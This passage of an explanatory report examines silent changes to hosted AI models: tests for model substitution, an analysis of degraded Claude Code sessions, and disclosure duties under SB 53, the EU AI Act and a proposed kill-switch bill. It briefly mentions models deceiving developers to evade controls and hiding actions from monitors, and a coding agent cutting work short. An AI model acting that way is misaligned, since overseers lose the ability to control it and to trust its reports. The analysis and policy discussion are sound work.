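Honest hosts also choose their own temperatures, penalties for repeated words and default system prompts, usually without documenting them. Testers who ignore these settings may mistake an honest host for a dishonest one. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish such differences from a hard-to-spot fraud in which the host answers most requests with the advertised model and sends the rest to a cheaper one.

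Their method runs each answer through the genuine model and measures how surprising its tokens are:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

An honest host's settings tend to shift the whole batch of answers, so the tester first finds the temperature at which the batch looks normal. Even at that temperature, answers from another model often stand out. The tester counts the answers with a z above 3 and compares the total with a limit set by running the genuine model under 16 to 19 honest configurations. In the main tests, the limit was between five and eight answers out of 200.

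The method's false-alarm rate was below 1% at 23 of the 26 real endpoints tested that appeared honest, and the highest rate was 6.9%. To measure detection, the researchers simulated cheating by mixing a substitute model's answers into the genuine model's. With 200 requests and a tenth of the answers substituted, the method caught the cheat at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions. The two older methods never did in the main tests, once the researchers had adjusted them to tolerate the same honest variation. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took a few minutes on a graphics processor.

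API-TAIL did much worse when the claimed model was Qwen3.8-27B and the substitute was its predecessor, Qwen3.6-27B, served by the developer's own platform. On longer answers, it detected the substitution at most 7% of the time, even when the older model wrote a quarter of those answers. In the known cases of fallback, vendors also sent requests to their own older models, which may be the hardest substitutes to recognise.

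All these substitution tests need a trusted reference copy of the model. Model equality testing uses it to produce genuine answers, the rank-based test to produce and score them, and API-TAIL to calculate what is improbable under the model. Testers don't have such a copy of a closed model, because the vendor keeps the weights. They can still compare the model's answers with its earlier ones, but this can't reveal a substitution made before the first test. They can also compare the same model on different cloud services, though a difference doesn't show which seller has the altered model. Contract terms may also restrict benchmarking.

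### What 6,852 Claude Code sessions recorded

Customers can also look for changes in the work a model does for them. In April 2026, an analysis of Claude Code logs circulated widely on GitHub. LeadDev attributes it to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. Fortune (2026) quotes a senior AI executive at AMD who called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

The full text seems to be *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, posted by benvanik (2026). A comment in *Issue*, a Hacker News thread about the GitHub complaint, quotes the same closing plea by Claude. The posted text credits someone called Ben with building the analysis tools and Claude Opus 4.6 with writing the report, so the logs may record a colleague's work rather than Laurenzo's own.

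The data cover 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls between January 30 and April 1. Claude read 6.6 files for every edit up to February 12, but only 2.0 between March 8 and March 23. The share of edits to files that Claude hadn't recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. These counts are better evidence than most complaints because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the answers, and editing a file without reading it could plausibly cause mistakes.

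The analysis attributes the problem to shorter reasoning. In March, Anthropic began hiding Claude's reasoning from the logs, but every block of reasoning still carried a signature, a string whose length correlated closely with the block's. From the signature lengths, benvanik estimates that the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 600 by mid-March.

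Some of the other evidence is weaker. A script that stepped in when Claude used phrases such as "good stopping point" fired 173 times after March 8 and not once before then. But its author had collected the phrases from incidents in the bad period, so the script was likely to find more of them there.

The workload had changed too. The user ran one to three sessions at a time in February, then from early March ran five to ten or more across ten projects. The percentages imply about 1,200 edits in the good period and 14,900 in the bad one, so the baseline comes from a fortnight of much lighter use. The claim that API requests rose 80-fold from February to March also looks unreliable. The analysis lists only 1,498 requests for all of February, while its other figures imply about 16,000 tool calls in the good fortnight alone.

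Anthropic later confirmed the analysis's main finding, that Claude Code had become worse. The analysis was also partly right about the cause, since the first confirmed change lowered the default reasoning effort. But the dates match poorly. The first of Anthropic's three changes came on March 4, and the logs overlapped with the second for only a week and ended before the third.

Most of the decline came before the first confirmed change. Reads per edit fell from 5.2 to 2.8 in the week of February 16, more than two weeks before that change. The ratio was 2.5 in the week of the change and between 1.6 and 2.2 afterwards. The confirmed causes could explain this later, smaller fall, but not the earlier one.

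There are several possible explanations. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, and that month it also let the model decide how long to think, the change that Boris Cherny later suspected. The user may also have moved on to different kinds of task. Outsiders can't distinguish these explanations from the published totals, though Anthropic probably could from its own records.

By the report's own estimate, the reasoning had already shrunk by about two-thirds before Anthropic hid any of it. This contradicts the report's opening claim that hiding the reasoning "correlates precisely" with the decline. Cherny's explanation, that the setting only affected what users could see, fits the data better.

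### Cause, intent and harm

Statistical tests detect a difference without identifying its cause. New chips, a software update and a different model can all trigger them. Chauvin and colleagues' tracking flagged an endpoint at the host Chutes where the probabilities had stayed the same but the tokens attached to them had changed. The cause was probably a superficial change to the tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens. Model equality testing can narrow down the cause a little, because it also measures how close the answers are to those of other known models, but a lower precision and a wrong setting may still look alike.

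Intent is even harder to detect. A host that serves a compressed model to save money and a host that loads the wrong file by mistake may produce identical answers. A regular pattern, such as a model getting worse whenever demand is high, would be better evidence of intent. benvanik looked for such a pattern and concluded that Anthropic was rationing Claude's reasoning according to load, but the evidence is poor. After March 8, estimated reasoning was shortest at 7pm Pacific time, but it was shorter overall in the evening and at night than during office hours. The estimate for 1am, the hour with the longest reasoning, is based on only 13 blocks of reasoning.

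A detectable change may do no harm. Log-probability tracking can detect a single step of retraining on one example, a change few customers would notice. Gao and colleagues found that their measure of distance accounted for only about 39% of the variation in score differences on a programming test. Customers have to test the model on their own work to learn whether a change harms them.

The cheapest tests may also miss a harmful change. Anthropic reports that the Claude Code faults of spring 2026 did not affect its API, so anyone tracking the API would have found nothing while programmers were losing days of work. Rare faults are hard to find too. Anthropic's routing error of August 2025 affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, so a tester who sent 200 requests at random would have received fewer than two bad answers on average.

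Closed flagship models are the hardest to check, although many people rely on them. In 2025, log probabilities were available for xAI's models and some of OpenAI's, including the GPT-4.1 series, but the field study had no endpoints from Anthropic or Google. Border inputs require neither probabilities nor weights, so they could work on some closed models. But when Chauvin and colleagues measured how common such inputs are, they excluded endpoints that cost more than an average of $0.50 per million tokens, which ruled out most flagships. The method also requires access to the first token the model produces. It failed on two OpenAI models at Amazon Bedrock because that token was in the reasoning, which the API hid.

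Cryptographic proofs could in principle show that a particular model produced a particular answer. But they require the vendor's cooperation, and one system takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model of only 13 billion parameters.

Users discovered ChatGPT's safety routing and the fallback from GPT-5.3-Codex without using statistics, because technical data in both products named the model that had answered. If a vendor removed that name, users would have to rely on much weaker clues.

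## What laws and company promises require

Most laws on advanced AI focus on catastrophes. They require companies to tell officials about deaths, stolen weights and models that escape control, but they give few rights to a customer whose model suddenly gets worse. The rule that best fits that customer's situation is a European consumer directive from 2019, which predates ChatGPT.

### California's SB 53

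California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report covers basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card with this information is enough. The duty applies only to deployment, so a developer doesn't have to publish a report when it switches a model off.

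SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law counts four things as critical safety incidents:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results
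- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The public doesn't see these reports. They are exempt from California's Public Records Act, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), though state officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual report, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. That report might show that a developer had lost control of a model, but it wouldn't name the developer.

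Few of the known cases would qualify as incidents. When Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards, nobody was hurt, nobody took the weights and the model didn't deceive Anthropic. Anthropic therefore probably had no duty to report the bypass under SB 53, and it publicly disclosed more than this law required. The lawsuits over GPT-4o allege individual deaths, but a catastrophic risk under SB 53 involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

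Anthropic's main defence of Fable 5 would also be weaker under SB 53. The law excludes risks from information that people can already find elsewhere, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't excuse its model by showing that a rival's model gives the same dangerous answer. This rule is sensible, because otherwise developers could all use each other's models as an excuse.

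An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and to report incidents within 72 hours, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 leaves out both requirements, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

### The allegation against OpenAI

SB 53 also turns some company promises into legal duties. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken this rule when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

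OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability "high". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards in case the model acted against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI answered that those safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity capability with the ability to work autonomously for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said it was confident it had complied with the law.

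This is an allegation, not a finding. The Attorney General enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If OpenAI's reading was reasonable, the exception could protect what it said about its compliance, but a court might still find it hadn't followed its own framework.

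The dispute shows a weakness in making voluntary promises binding. Proving a violation is much harder when a company writes "we will take appropriate measures" than when it names the measures. Developers can also weaken a promise later, as long as they publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

### When is a change substantial?

SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". Large developers have to describe in their frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report, so each writes its own test. The same change could therefore require a new report from one company but not from another. Smaller frontier developers have to make the same decision but don't have to publish how they make it.

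It's also unclear whether changing the software around a model, such as its router or system prompt, creates a "modified version" of the model if the weights stay the same. New weights clearly could create one. SB 53 measures models by the computing power used to train them, which suggests that its drafters had weights in mind. But the law also defines an AI model broadly, as a "machine-based system" that turns inputs into outputs, and a lawyer could argue that this includes the software around the weights.

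The EU's AI Act defines "substantial modification" mainly for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The term means a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes responsible for the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold may be a reasonable way to decide who has to comply with the AI Act, but it would be a bad way to decide when customers need to know about a change. Anthropic's instruction to keep Claude Code's answers short required no training, yet one test score fell by 3%. Some researchers have proposed numerical triggers based on a model's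 performance, but neither SB 53 nor the AI Act contains one.

### Incident reports in New York and Europe

New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, is similar to SB 53 but has a shorter reporting deadline. Large developers will have to report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it happened. This wording gives companies some leeway, because the 72 hours don't begin while a company is still working out what went wrong, and Anthropic took weeks to trace some of its faults in 2025. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers and publish annual reports.

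The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold for incidents than California's law. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. Providers must report serious incidents, and possible ways to correct them, to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident can be a single death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights.

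The EU's Code of Practice for these models turns "undue delay" into deadlines. A company that signs it has two days to make a first report if its model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. It must send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Code is voluntary, but signing it is a straightforward way for companies to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the Act.

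The Code also covers changes that haven't caused an incident. Signatories give the AI Office a report explaining why each model's risks are acceptable. If further training, new tools or more computing time per answer would seriously undermine that explanation, the company must update the report before it releases the change in the EU. Companies publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

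### The Commission's power to recall a model

*Article 93* of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a provider to restrict a general-purpose model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The only condition is that these steps be "necessary and appropriate".

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls them the most extreme measures available. The AI Office can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding. Most disputes will probably end this way, because a provider would much rather add a safeguard than lose the European market.

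Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that ignores a request. The fine can be up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act defines withdrawal of an AI system as stopping further supply, and recall as getting the system back from the organisations using it, taking it out of service or disabling it. For a hosted model, the two would be much the same. A recall could not reach every copy of an open-weight model.

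Article 93 doesn't require the Commission or the provider to tell users why a model is no longer available. Users would notice a complete recall, but if a provider agreed during the dialogue to make its model refuse more questions, they might see the refusals without learning that a regulator had wanted them.

### A consumer's right to know about changes

Article 19 of EU Directive 2019/770 comes closest to a general duty to tell users about changes. It covers digital services that companies supply to consumers over time, so it should apply to a ChatGPT or Claude subscription. It can also protect people who give personal data instead of paying, unless the company uses the data only to provide the service or comply with the law.

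A company may always make changes that keep the service working as the contract and the directive require, such as security fixes. If it wants to go further, it must meet these conditions:

- the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it
- the consumer pays nothing extra
- the company tells the consumer about the change clearly

If the change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the company must also give reasonable advance notice in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. The consumer then has at least 30 days to end the contract free of charge and get back any money paid in advance for the remaining period. This right to end the contract does not apply if the company lets the consumer keep the old version at no extra cost.

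When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, a French subscriber who had paid for a year of ChatGPT mainly to use that model would have had a decent argument that the harm was more than minor and that an announcement on OpenAI's website was not enough. OpenAI could answer that the contract covered ChatGPT as a whole and that the newer models were better. A court would have to consider the service's nature, quality and functionality, and couldn't rely only on the subscriber's attachment to GPT-4o.

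The right to leave adds little for someone who pays monthly and can cancel anyway. The duty to inform is more useful because it applies even when the harm is minor. But the directive protects only people acting outside their trade or profession, so a freelance programmer who lost a week to the Claude Code bug couldn't use it. It also has no public register of changes, so a company could email every affected consumer without telling researchers, journalists or business customers.

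### Washington's mostly voluntary rules

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on June 2, 2026. It directed agencies to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers could give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order stated that nothing in that part authorised mandatory licensing. It set no rules for changing or removing a model after release.

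Ten days later the administration used export controls to force Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. This was legally consistent with the order, which left agencies' existing powers intact. But a company that read only the order would have had little reason to expect a sudden suspension.

Outsiders can't easily check how the arrangement works. The order made the cyber benchmarks classified, and Forlini (2026) reported in August that the White House would not publish the evaluation framework it had reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. The government had already worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 in July. If officials ask for a stricter safeguard in such talks, users have no right to be told.

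The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment. An internal team and an outside auditor would check that the controls work and report to a committee of independent board members, which would make sure the company fixes any problems. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new legal requirements.

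The accord originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have now agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a roadmap for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board review by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A good auditor might well find an unannounced change that weakened a safeguard, but would report it to the board, not to customers.

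### The AI Kill Switch bill

On July 23, 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, announced a bill that would require an AI kill switch (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Two weeks later, Lieu was still urging Congress to pass it (Congressman Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

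The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. These companies would have to be able to stop a system from answering, cut off particular users and shut the system down. They would also have to report a "covered incident" to the Secretary of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning about it.

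The bill covers disasters, such as unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. It also covers a system hiding an action from a monitoring mechanism, even if no harm results, so a coding assistant that concealed a failed command could in theory lead to a federal report. The bill excludes structured testing but might still cover many trivial incidents.

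After a covered incident, the Secretary could order anything from suspending one account to a complete shutdown, as long as the action was proportionate. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't reply within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

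The bill has better rules on notice than most of the others. A company under an order would have to tell each user, as far as practicable, that the order existed and how it might affect them. It would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, which would help investigators work out what had happened. The Secretary would explain the decision to Congress, but users would have no right to the reasons. Non-public information that companies submitted would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

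However, this duty to notify users applies only when the government orders the action. If a company shut down a dangerous model on its own initiative, it would have to report any covered incident to Homeland Security but would not have to notify its customers. The bill probably would not have authorised the June suspension of Fable 5, because apparently no covered incident had occurred.

| Rule | Who must comply | What triggers the duty | Who hears, and when | What the public learns |
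|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, transparency reports | Frontier developers | A new or substantially modified model | Everyone, by the time of deployment | The report, possibly with redactions |
| SB 53, incident reports | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | State officials within 15 days, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Anonymised annual reports from 2027 |
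| RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Large frontier developers | A safety incident | New York State within 72 hours | Annual reports from the new office |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of models with systemic risk; the Code's deadlines apply to signatories | A serious incident | The AI Office within 2 to 15 days | No automatic notice |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Providers of general-purpose models | A request from the Commission | The provider; no fixed deadline | No automatic notice |
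| Directive 2019/770, Article 19 | Companies serving EU consumers | A change beyond what keeps the service in conformity | Affected consumers, reasonably in advance if the harm is more than minor | Whatever those consumers pass on |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Nobody; developers may take part | A planned release of a covered model | The government, up to 30 days before other trusted partners | No automatic notice |
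| White House Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Continuous monitoring and audits | A board committee; no fixed reporting deadline | A roadmap for technical controls |
| AI Kill Switch bill, not law in August 2026 | Companies earning $500 million or more from covered AI | A covered incident or a government order | Homeland Security within 15 days; users as soon as practicable after an order | Possibly the order, but not the company's confidential submissions |

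### What companies promise

Customers have to rely mainly on the vendor's own policy to know how long a model will last. OpenAI's notice periods run up to six months, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Amazon generally promises six months' notice on Bedrock, which helps explain why an old Claude model can remain available there after Anthropic retires it.

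These policies mainly protect developers who use an API. Individual ChatGPT subscribers had only Altman's promise of "plenty of notice" before losing GPT-4o, and they got fifteen days. The policies also cover only retirement, so while a model is still on sale, a vendor can lower its default reasoning effort or send more of its requests to a fallback without having to give notice.

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement about its development and use, and to record any preferences the model expressed about future models, though it didn't promise to act on them. Its reasons included users' attachment to particular models, the research value of old models and the possibility that models have morally relevant experiences.

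Keeping the weights makes retirement reversible in principle. Researchers could later investigate a fault in an old model, and Anthropic could put it back on sale. But the promise gives customers no right to use the stored model. Anthropic separately decided to keep Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after retiring it in January 2026.

Safety frameworks deal mostly with whether to release a model, but the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also covered models already in use. If a model turned out to need stronger safeguards than it had, Anthropic could block some answers, switch to a less capable model for certain topics or make its monitoring more sensitive. If these measures weren't enough, it would take the model down and replace it with a less capable one until the safeguards were ready.

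That was an unusually clear rule for withdrawing a model. Its milder steps included fallback, which Anthropic later used for Fable 5. But the policy didn't commit Anthropic to telling users which step it had taken. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that relies more on published risk reports and less on fixed commitments. SB 53 now requires a company that rewrites its own rule to explain the new wording, but a rule the company can rewrite still protects customers much less than a law would.

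### A vendor quietly tightens a classifier

Suppose Marlow, the invented vendor from the first section, is now a large frontier developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice. An outside tester shows Marlow how to get dangerous biology advice from Marlow 4. That night Marlow lowers the score at which its biology classifier blocks a request. The classifier now blocks 4% of harmless medical questions, up from 1%, and Marlow tells nobody about the change.

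In California, Marlow has no incident to report, because the tester harmed nobody. It might have to publish a new transparency report if the stricter classifier made Marlow 4 a "substantially modified" model, but Marlow wrote the test for that and is unlikely to have included a threshold change. Few companies would specify a classifier threshold in their safety framework, but if Marlow's framework specified the old one, the company would have to follow the framework or revise it, and publish any material revision within 30 days.

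Marlow probably doesn't have to tell the EU's AI Office anything either. A stricter classifier makes the model safer, so it doesn't undermine Marlow's explanation of why the risks are acceptable. If Marlow had loosened the classifier instead, it might have had to update its report first. The safety rules therefore give users little protection against changes that make a model less useful, though they can cover changes that make it more dangerous.

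One of Marlow's subscribers is a retired nurse in Lyon who uses the app to check whether her husband's medicines interact. The app now refuses some of her questions. As a consumer, she may have a right under Article 19 to be told about the change. Marlow would reply that closing a dangerous gap was necessary to keep the service secure, in which case Article 19 wouldn't apply. Its argument is quite strong for dangerous questions but weaker for harmless ones, particularly if a narrower classifier was available. Even if she wins, she may get only a notice, because a court could find that a few extra refusals do only minor harm.

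A hospital in Ohio sends Marlow 4 thousands of similar questions through the API. Because the hospital is neither a consumer nor in the EU, it can rely only on its contract. Most API contracts let the vendor adjust its safeguards, and Marlow's retirement policy doesn't apply because Marlow 4 is still available. Marlow takes much less legal risk by saying nothing than it would by falsely telling the hospital that nothing had changed, which could be deceptive under American consumer-protection or contract law.

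Marlow's position would change if it had acted because someone had already used Marlow 4 to poison a person. One death could count as a serious incident in the EU, which would require a first report within ten days. In California, one death would fall far short of the 50-person threshold. The nurse and the hospital would still have no right to read the European report.

### Cars and medical devices

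Recalls of cars and medical devices are much more public. An American carmaker that finds a safety defect must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration within five working days. The agency publishes the company's report, which describes the defect, the events that led the company to recognise it and the planned remedy. The company must also write to owners, normally within 60 days, and repair the cars free of charge.

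Medical device manufacturers generally have ten working days to report a repair or removal they make to reduce a health risk. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then publicly lists the product, the reason and the action taken, and ranks the recall by how serious the danger is. Manufacturers don't have to report less serious repairs, but they must record why they didn't.

If AI vendors followed rules like those for carmakers, a public database might have listed Anthropic's server faults with their dates and causes. One objection is that AI products change far more often than cars. Anthropic can list dozens of changes to Claude Code in a day, and if each came with a formal notice, customers would soon stop reading them.

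But carmakers also update software remotely, and only a safety defect triggers the recall rules. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because Autopilot's controls might not prevent drivers from misusing it. Owners could receive the fix at home as a software update. The public still got an explanation of the defect, even though Tesla could have changed the software without giving one.

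To handle frequent updates, the FDA also lets the maker of a device that uses AI submit a plan describing which changes it expects to make and how it will test them. Once the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again each time. An AI vendor could similarly publish a range for its classifier's false alarm rate and notify customers only when the rate leaves that range. Customers would then know roughly what to expect without reading about every adjustment.

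The comparison with recalls is weaker for ordinary losses of quality. Recall laws protect people from injury, so they don't cover a car that becomes slightly less pleasant to drive. Most declines in the quality of a chatbot's answers aren't safety defects either. Recalls are a good precedent for publishing dangerous faults, but Article 19 is a better one for telling customers that a product they pay for has become less useful.

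Publishing a fault can also help attackers. If a vendor described exactly how someone had got around a biology classifier, others could try the same technique on that model or on a rival's. Security researchers have long faced this problem with ordinary software. Google's Project Zero, which looks for security flaws, normally gives a vendor 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details. This approach works less well for AI models, because a vendor may block one version of a technique and leave similar ones working, so some details should probably stay secret for much longer.

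That is a reason to withhold the technique, but Marlow could still have told its customers that its biology classifier had become stricter. SB 53 similarly lets a developer remove details from published documents to protect public safety or its trade secrets, but the developer must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the full version for five years. Secrecy also doesn't improve security when the fault is that a chatbot flatters users or a coding assistant loses its earlier reasoning, because attackers can't exploit those faults.

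## What vendors publish about changes to their models

Since the law leaves most of the details to vendors, customers depend on what vendors publish in release notes, system cards and retirement schedules. Abraham and Bucknall examined these documents for their August 2026 study of silent updates. They found that vendors publish a lot about new models and much less about changes to models people already use.

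Their study sorts changes into three layers:

- model changes, such as further training or quantisation
- system changes, such as a new system prompt, classifier, router or limit on reasoning
- surface changes, such as running different versions in the chatbot and the API, or switching models in the middle of a conversation

A material change in any layer counts as silent unless the vendor publicly connects it to a named version and a date. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would "soon" reroute sensitive conversations, but this announcement would fail the test because it gave no date.

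Abraham and Bucknall scored nine developers that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They asked 29 questions about each, on topics such as version names, release notes, retirement and safety tests. They also used the documents of seven inference hosts to answer four separate questions about those hosts. One author did all the scoring and collected more than 270 pieces of evidence, each with a source, a date and the relevant passage. Archived web pages helped show what vendors had published up to a year earlier. The other author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores.

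The developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI scored highest with 23, followed by Cohere with 22 and Anthropic with 20. Meta came last with 8.

### What the release notes contain

Eight of the nine developers keep release notes, which usually cover launches and prices in detail. Only three or four describe changes to an existing model's behavior (the study gives both figures), and two flag changes that affect safety.

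A typical entry in OpenAI's API changelog, from July 30, 2026, announced that GPT-5.6 Luna would cost 80% less, which let customers calculate the effect on their bills. An equally precise note about behaviour is harder to write because the vendor first has to measure the change, such as how much more often the model refuses medical questions. But six of the nine vendors already publish safety comparisons between one version and the next, so they could run some of the same tests when they change a model between launches.

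Seven of the developers also run a chatbot, and none of them disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot used. Only Mistral included changes to its chatbot in its notes for developers. Someone who tests a model through the API therefore can't assume that the results apply to the chatbot.

At least one vendor's disclosure has since improved. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) named a new version, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, on October 17, 2026, and recorded that the website and app had also moved to it. A November entry explained that the app combines the model with search and safety features, which API customers must switch on themselves. So the app and the API may answer differently even when they use the same snapshot.

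Customers of inference hosts face similar differences. By default, Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. Cohere retired the March 2024 version of its Command R model from its own API in September 2025, but Amazon's Bedrock kept selling it for another eleven months. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it runs each model. It sells OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq sells the same model without disclosing the precision.

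### Eleven versions of deepseek-chat

DeepSeek's notes on its deepseek-chat alias were fairly good. Between May 2024 and December 2025 they listed ten upgrades, each with a date and nearly always a precise version name. A customer-service bot that a developer finished testing on V3.1 on September 21, 2025 would have switched to V3.1-Terminus on September 22 and to V3.2-Exp on September 29, without the developer changing any code. By April 2026 DeepSeek had pointed the alias to an eleventh version, V4-Flash, and announced that the alias would stop working on July 24.

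DeepSeek published the version and date of each change, so none of them was silent by the study's definition. Abraham and Bucknall rightly use the example to show that a model can change while its name stays the same, but it isn't evidence that DeepSeek hid anything.

The notes mostly report improvements, such as higher test scores, better Chinese writing and fewer stray characters. None of the ten entries mentions a task that the new version did worse on, or a change in what it would refuse. Ten upgrades probably made something worse, so customers would still need to test each version.

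Release notes can also be wrong. In its entry for January 20, 2025, DeepSeek introduced deepseek-reasoner as the name for its new R1 model, but in the next sentence it told developers to use that name to call V3, a different model.

DeepSeek has also changed the models behind more specific names. It put a retrained model behind deepseek-v4-flash in July 2026. In September it retired that model and temporarily redirected requests for it to V4.1 Flash. It documented both changes, but a developer who saw "v4" in the name might not have thought to check for changes.

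### Which version did the vendor test?

A system card reports tests on particular versions of a model. Customers can rely on the results only if they are using one of those versions, or something very close to it. Abraham and Bucknall call the link between the tested version and the one in use a chain of custody, a term the police use for tracking evidence. They took each developer's latest safety document and checked whether it named the exact version tested, whether customers could still use that version, and whether outsiders had enough detail to repeat the tests. They found no complete chain at any of the nine developers.

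OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 doesn't specify which snapshot OpenAI tested, though it is otherwise thorough, running to forty pages and giving safety scores by category for several variants. It calls the models gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while the API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. An auditor could guess that OpenAI tested the August 7 snapshot, since GPT-5 launched that day, but couldn't confirm it. Once OpenAI shuts that snapshot down in December 2026, outsiders won't be able to rerun the tests on it.

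Some published test results come from model versions that vendors never sold. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which assesses OpenAI's disclosures about its o3 model, quotes the system card's description of the testing. OpenAI ran some tests on intermediate versions during training and a final set on the versions it was preparing to launch.

Anthropic comes closest to linking its published test results to the model customers use. It gives its models fixed names that customers can call, and it states that it tested the final version of Claude Opus 4.7. However, some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but customers can't reproduce those figures with the model they get.

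The study found that no vendor lets outsiders connect its API to its safety tests, but that result depends partly on how strictly the criterion is read. Under the study's rubric, a vendor passes if outsiders can match the two using public information. Anthropic arguably passes, because the name in the API corresponds to the name on the system card. But when Abraham and Bucknall explain why no vendor passed, they ask for something no vendor offers, which is a way to verify that the weights, system prompt and classifiers in use are the same ones the vendor tested.

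The stricter standard is desirable because Anthropic's server faults showed that even an honest vendor can be wrong about what its customers are getting. But a closed model could hardly meet that standard today, because cryptographic proofs are still far too slow, so the zero partly reflects a lack of suitable technology. Vendors could much more easily print the exact name of the tested snapshot in the system card, but eight of the nine don't.

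### What a content hash can prove

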